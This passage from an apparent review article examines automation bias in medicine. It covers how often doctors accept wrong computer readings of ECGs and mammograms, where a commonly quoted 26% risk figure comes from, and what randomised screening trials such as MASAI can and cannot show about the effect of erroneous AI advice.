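### Why rare errors could be harder to notice

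The frequency of errors may be the most important of these differences. Real software should be wrong much less often than the advice in the experiments, so doctors might miss a larger share of its errors. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in hundreds of recommendations has little reason to keep checking and little experience of what an error looks like. Rejecting less advice can also be sensible when a system is usually right, as in the earlier signal detection example.

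Goddard cites several experiments in which people monitored a highly reliable system less closely and missed more of its failures. People sometimes performed better with less reliable systems because they stayed alert. Much of this evidence comes from aviation and similar monitoring tasks. She also notes that the studies she reviewed rarely stated how accurate the software was.

Total harm can fall when errors become rarer, even if doctors miss a larger share of them. Radiologists in Gaube's experiment accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses suggested to them. A quarter of all the suggestions were wrong, so they accepted about 125 errors per 1,000 cases. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had accepted every error, they would have accepted 50 per 1,000. The experiments could therefore understate how likely a doctor is to follow a particular error but overstate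 how many patients such errors affect.

### Heart rhythms that the computer misread

Computers have interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for decades. Doctors are supposed to check the computer's reading, so researchers can use old ECGs to study how doctors respond to wrong advice in routine care.

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) re-examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that increases the risk of stroke. The computer was wrong about 442 of them (19%), which came from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. As a result, 39 patients received treatment they didn't need, including drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots, and 90 had unnecessary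 tests.

Forty-three patients were misdiagnosed with paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes. This mistake is hard to correct because a later ECG with a normal rhythm doesn't rule the condition out.

In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) describe a similar study at 31 Swedish primary care centres. Over six months, the computer reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them (9%). The researchers found a record of the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of these 89 patients. The doctors had accepted the wrong reading in 36 cases (47%) and corrected it in 41.

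Twelve patients started anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, because of the wrong diagnosis. None had major bleeding on record, and five later received a correct diagnosis. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist to look at the ECG, and the cardiologist's opinion led to a correct diagnosis every time. This is encouraging evidence for second opinions from specialists, but doctors who called a cardiologist may already have doubted the computer.

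Lindow and colleagues also cite a hospital study by Hwan Bae and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Setting | Computer readings that were wrong | Wrong readings left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 24% |
| Hwan Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

In the second and third studies, doctors in primary care left about three times as many errors uncorrected as those in hospital. The results should have been similar if the frequency of errors were the main influence. Lindow and colleagues point out that primary care doctors need very broad knowledge and can't all be skilled at reading ECGs, and that several of the false readings were hard to detect. Because the studies used different software, they don't rule out an effect from errors being rare, but they don't clearly support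 one.

All three studies began with ECGs on which the computer had reported an abnormal rhythm, so they can't show how often doctors made omission errors, missing atrial fibrillation because the computer had failed to report it.

They also have no record of what the doctors would have decided without the computer. The 24% and 47% therefore include doctors who would have made the same mistake anyway, so the rates of negative consultation must be lower.

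### Where the 26% figure comes from

Some experiments did have doctors read ECGs both with and without the computer's interpretation, and they are the main source of a figure that researchers often quote: wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but it comes from an earlier systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012). Goddard's thesis contains the full calculation, which pools four experiments:

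| Experiment | Task | Wrong decisions with faulty computer output | Wrong decisions in the comparison group | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson 1995 | Reading ECGs | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai 2003 | Reading ECGs | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Sowan 2006 | Checking drug infusions | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| Southern 2009 | Reading ECGs | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
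| All four | | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The pooled relative risk of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44) corresponds to an absolute increase of about 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%. Roughly four fifths of the wrong decisions people made with faulty output would therefore have happened without it. If the same were true of the Swedish doctors, the computer would account for only about 10 of the 47 percentage points. That is a guess, because the doctors may have been better or worse at reading ECGs than the people in the experiments.

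The ECG cases were hard even without misleading advice. The table shows that physicians without the computer's reading gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. Lindow and colleagues report that only 24% and 10% of the physicians in Hillson's experiment corrected the computer on the two ECGs it had misread, but given how hard the cases were, these low rates don't necessarily show extreme deference.

The four experiments also differ more than a single pooled figure suggests. Sowan's comparison group checked infusions against handwritten orders instead of computer-generated ones, while the comparison groups in the other three experiments had no computer reading.

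Goddard's text and table also give different numbers for Southern's experiment. The text has 56 wrong interpretations with the computer's reading and 49 without, while the table has 45 and 25. The text's numbers are probably the sizes of the two groups, because the table's totals of 112 and 98 are exactly twice as large, as they would be if every doctor made two decisions. Southern's experiment has less than a tenth of the weight in the pooled result, and leaving it out lowers the relative risk only to about 1.23.

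Rosbach and colleagues compared their own 7% rate of negative consultations with a range of 6% to 11% from the same review, which drew on four other studies. In Friedman's 1999 study, doctors lost a correct diagnosis in 6% of cases after consulting the software and gained one in 12%. Berner counted 21 negative consultations in 272 cases (8%) in 2003, and McKibbon reported 11% in 2006.

In Westbrook's 2005 study, clinicians changed 7% of all their answers from right to wrong after using the system (the negative consultation rate). Only 29% of their answers were right beforehand, so they abandoned about a quarter of their correct answers. They still improved to 50% correct, because they corrected about four wrong answers for each right one they abandoned.

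Goddard left these four studies out of the pooled calculation because none had a control group to show how many answers would have changed anyway. In McKibbon's study, physicians also chose which electronic resources to consult, so some may have changed their answers after reading a reference work rather than a machine recommendation.

### Software that marks mammograms

Breast screening provides older evidence on omission errors. Computer-aided detection (CAD), a forerunner of today's AI systems, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram to help radiologists notice cancers they might overlook.

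In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers examined mammograms with CAD output and decided which of 60 women to recall for more tests. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. Another 19 readers then judged the same mammograms without CAD. Readers with CAD detected significantly fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark.

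This looks like an omission error, because the readers with CAD missed cancers that others could find on the same images. However, the researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they added the second group afterwards to explain an unexpected result. So differences in skill could account for part of the gap.

An average can hide such effects when most of the marks are right. In the study AuntMinnieEurope described, CAD did not change how many cancers readers detected overall. But in a further analysis, it helped or harmed detection depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Povyakalo and colleagues found that CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue and lowered it by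 14.5 points among the six best.

The best readers lost the most here, which is surprising because expertise seemed to protect doctors in the experiments with planted errors. One explanation is that the best readers would have found more of the subtle cancers on their own, so there were more they could miss because the software left them unmarked. With only six readers in the group, the size of the loss is uncertain.

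Not every study of CAD found automation bias. Goddard lists four in which inaccurate output reduced both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear) and four in which CAD increased sensitivity but reduced specificity. In a study by Moberg, readers resisted the software's false alarms, which were easy to dismiss because they were usually in different places from the false alarms people would raise themselves.

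In the best-known comparison from routine screening, accuracy was lower with CAD. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that in Fenton's large study, accuracy was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. This measure, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a more suspicious reading than a randomly chosen woman without it. The lower figure could mean that radiologists missed cancers that CAD hadn't marked, recalled healthy women because of false marks, or both. It doesn't show how any individual radiologist responded to a wrong mark.

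### What randomised screening trials measure

Newer AI has done much better in screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The full analysis included 105,934 women:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
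| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial reports only overall outcomes, so it cannot isolate the influence of wrong advice. At these sensitivities, AI-supported reading would find 805 of every 1,000 cancers and standard reading 738, a net gain of 67. That gain could mean that radiologists found 67 extra cancers thanks to the AI and lost none, or that they found 107 extra and missed 40 they would have caught without it. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with the AI, so the trial changed their workload as well as the information they saw.

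The rate of cancers found between screenings limits how much net harm the AI could have done. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI gave no warning, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so an increase of more than about 18% is unlikely. Commission errors also can't have caused many more unnecessary recalls than the AI prevented, because specificity was the same in both groups.

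Trials of AI in colonoscopy have the same limitation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one with 685 patients, in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. This measure records only whether the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, so she counts as successful even if she removes one that the AI marked and misses an unmarked one nearby.

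Audits of deployed software often test the software on its own. The same review cites an audit of a sepsis model already in clinical use. The model had an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Doctors who used it must have received a lot of poor advice, but the audit doesn't show how often they acted on it. The trials of language models described earlier did record how physicians responded to advice, but they used written or filmed cases instead of patients in a clinic.

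### Why wrong advice is hard to study in practice

To count negative consultations in real care, researchers would need to know the doctor's judgment before seeing the advice, the software's recommendation, the doctor's final decision and the correct answer. The ECG studies have all of these except the doctor's initial judgment. MASAI's published results give only totals for each group, with none of this information for individual readings.

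A hospital could fill the gap by having the computer read every ECG but hiding its reading from the doctor on a random half. Specialists would later identify the ECGs the computer had misread, and researchers could compare doctors' mistakes on those ECGs when the reading was shown and when it was hidden. Unlike asking doctors for a judgement before they see the computer's reading, this wouldn't give them an answer of their own to defend.

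Such a study would take a long time because the errors are rare. In Tsai's experiment, a wrong computer reading increased mistakes by about nine percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need about 960 misread ECGs. The 31 Swedish centres produced 89 in six months, so collecting 960 would take them more than five years.
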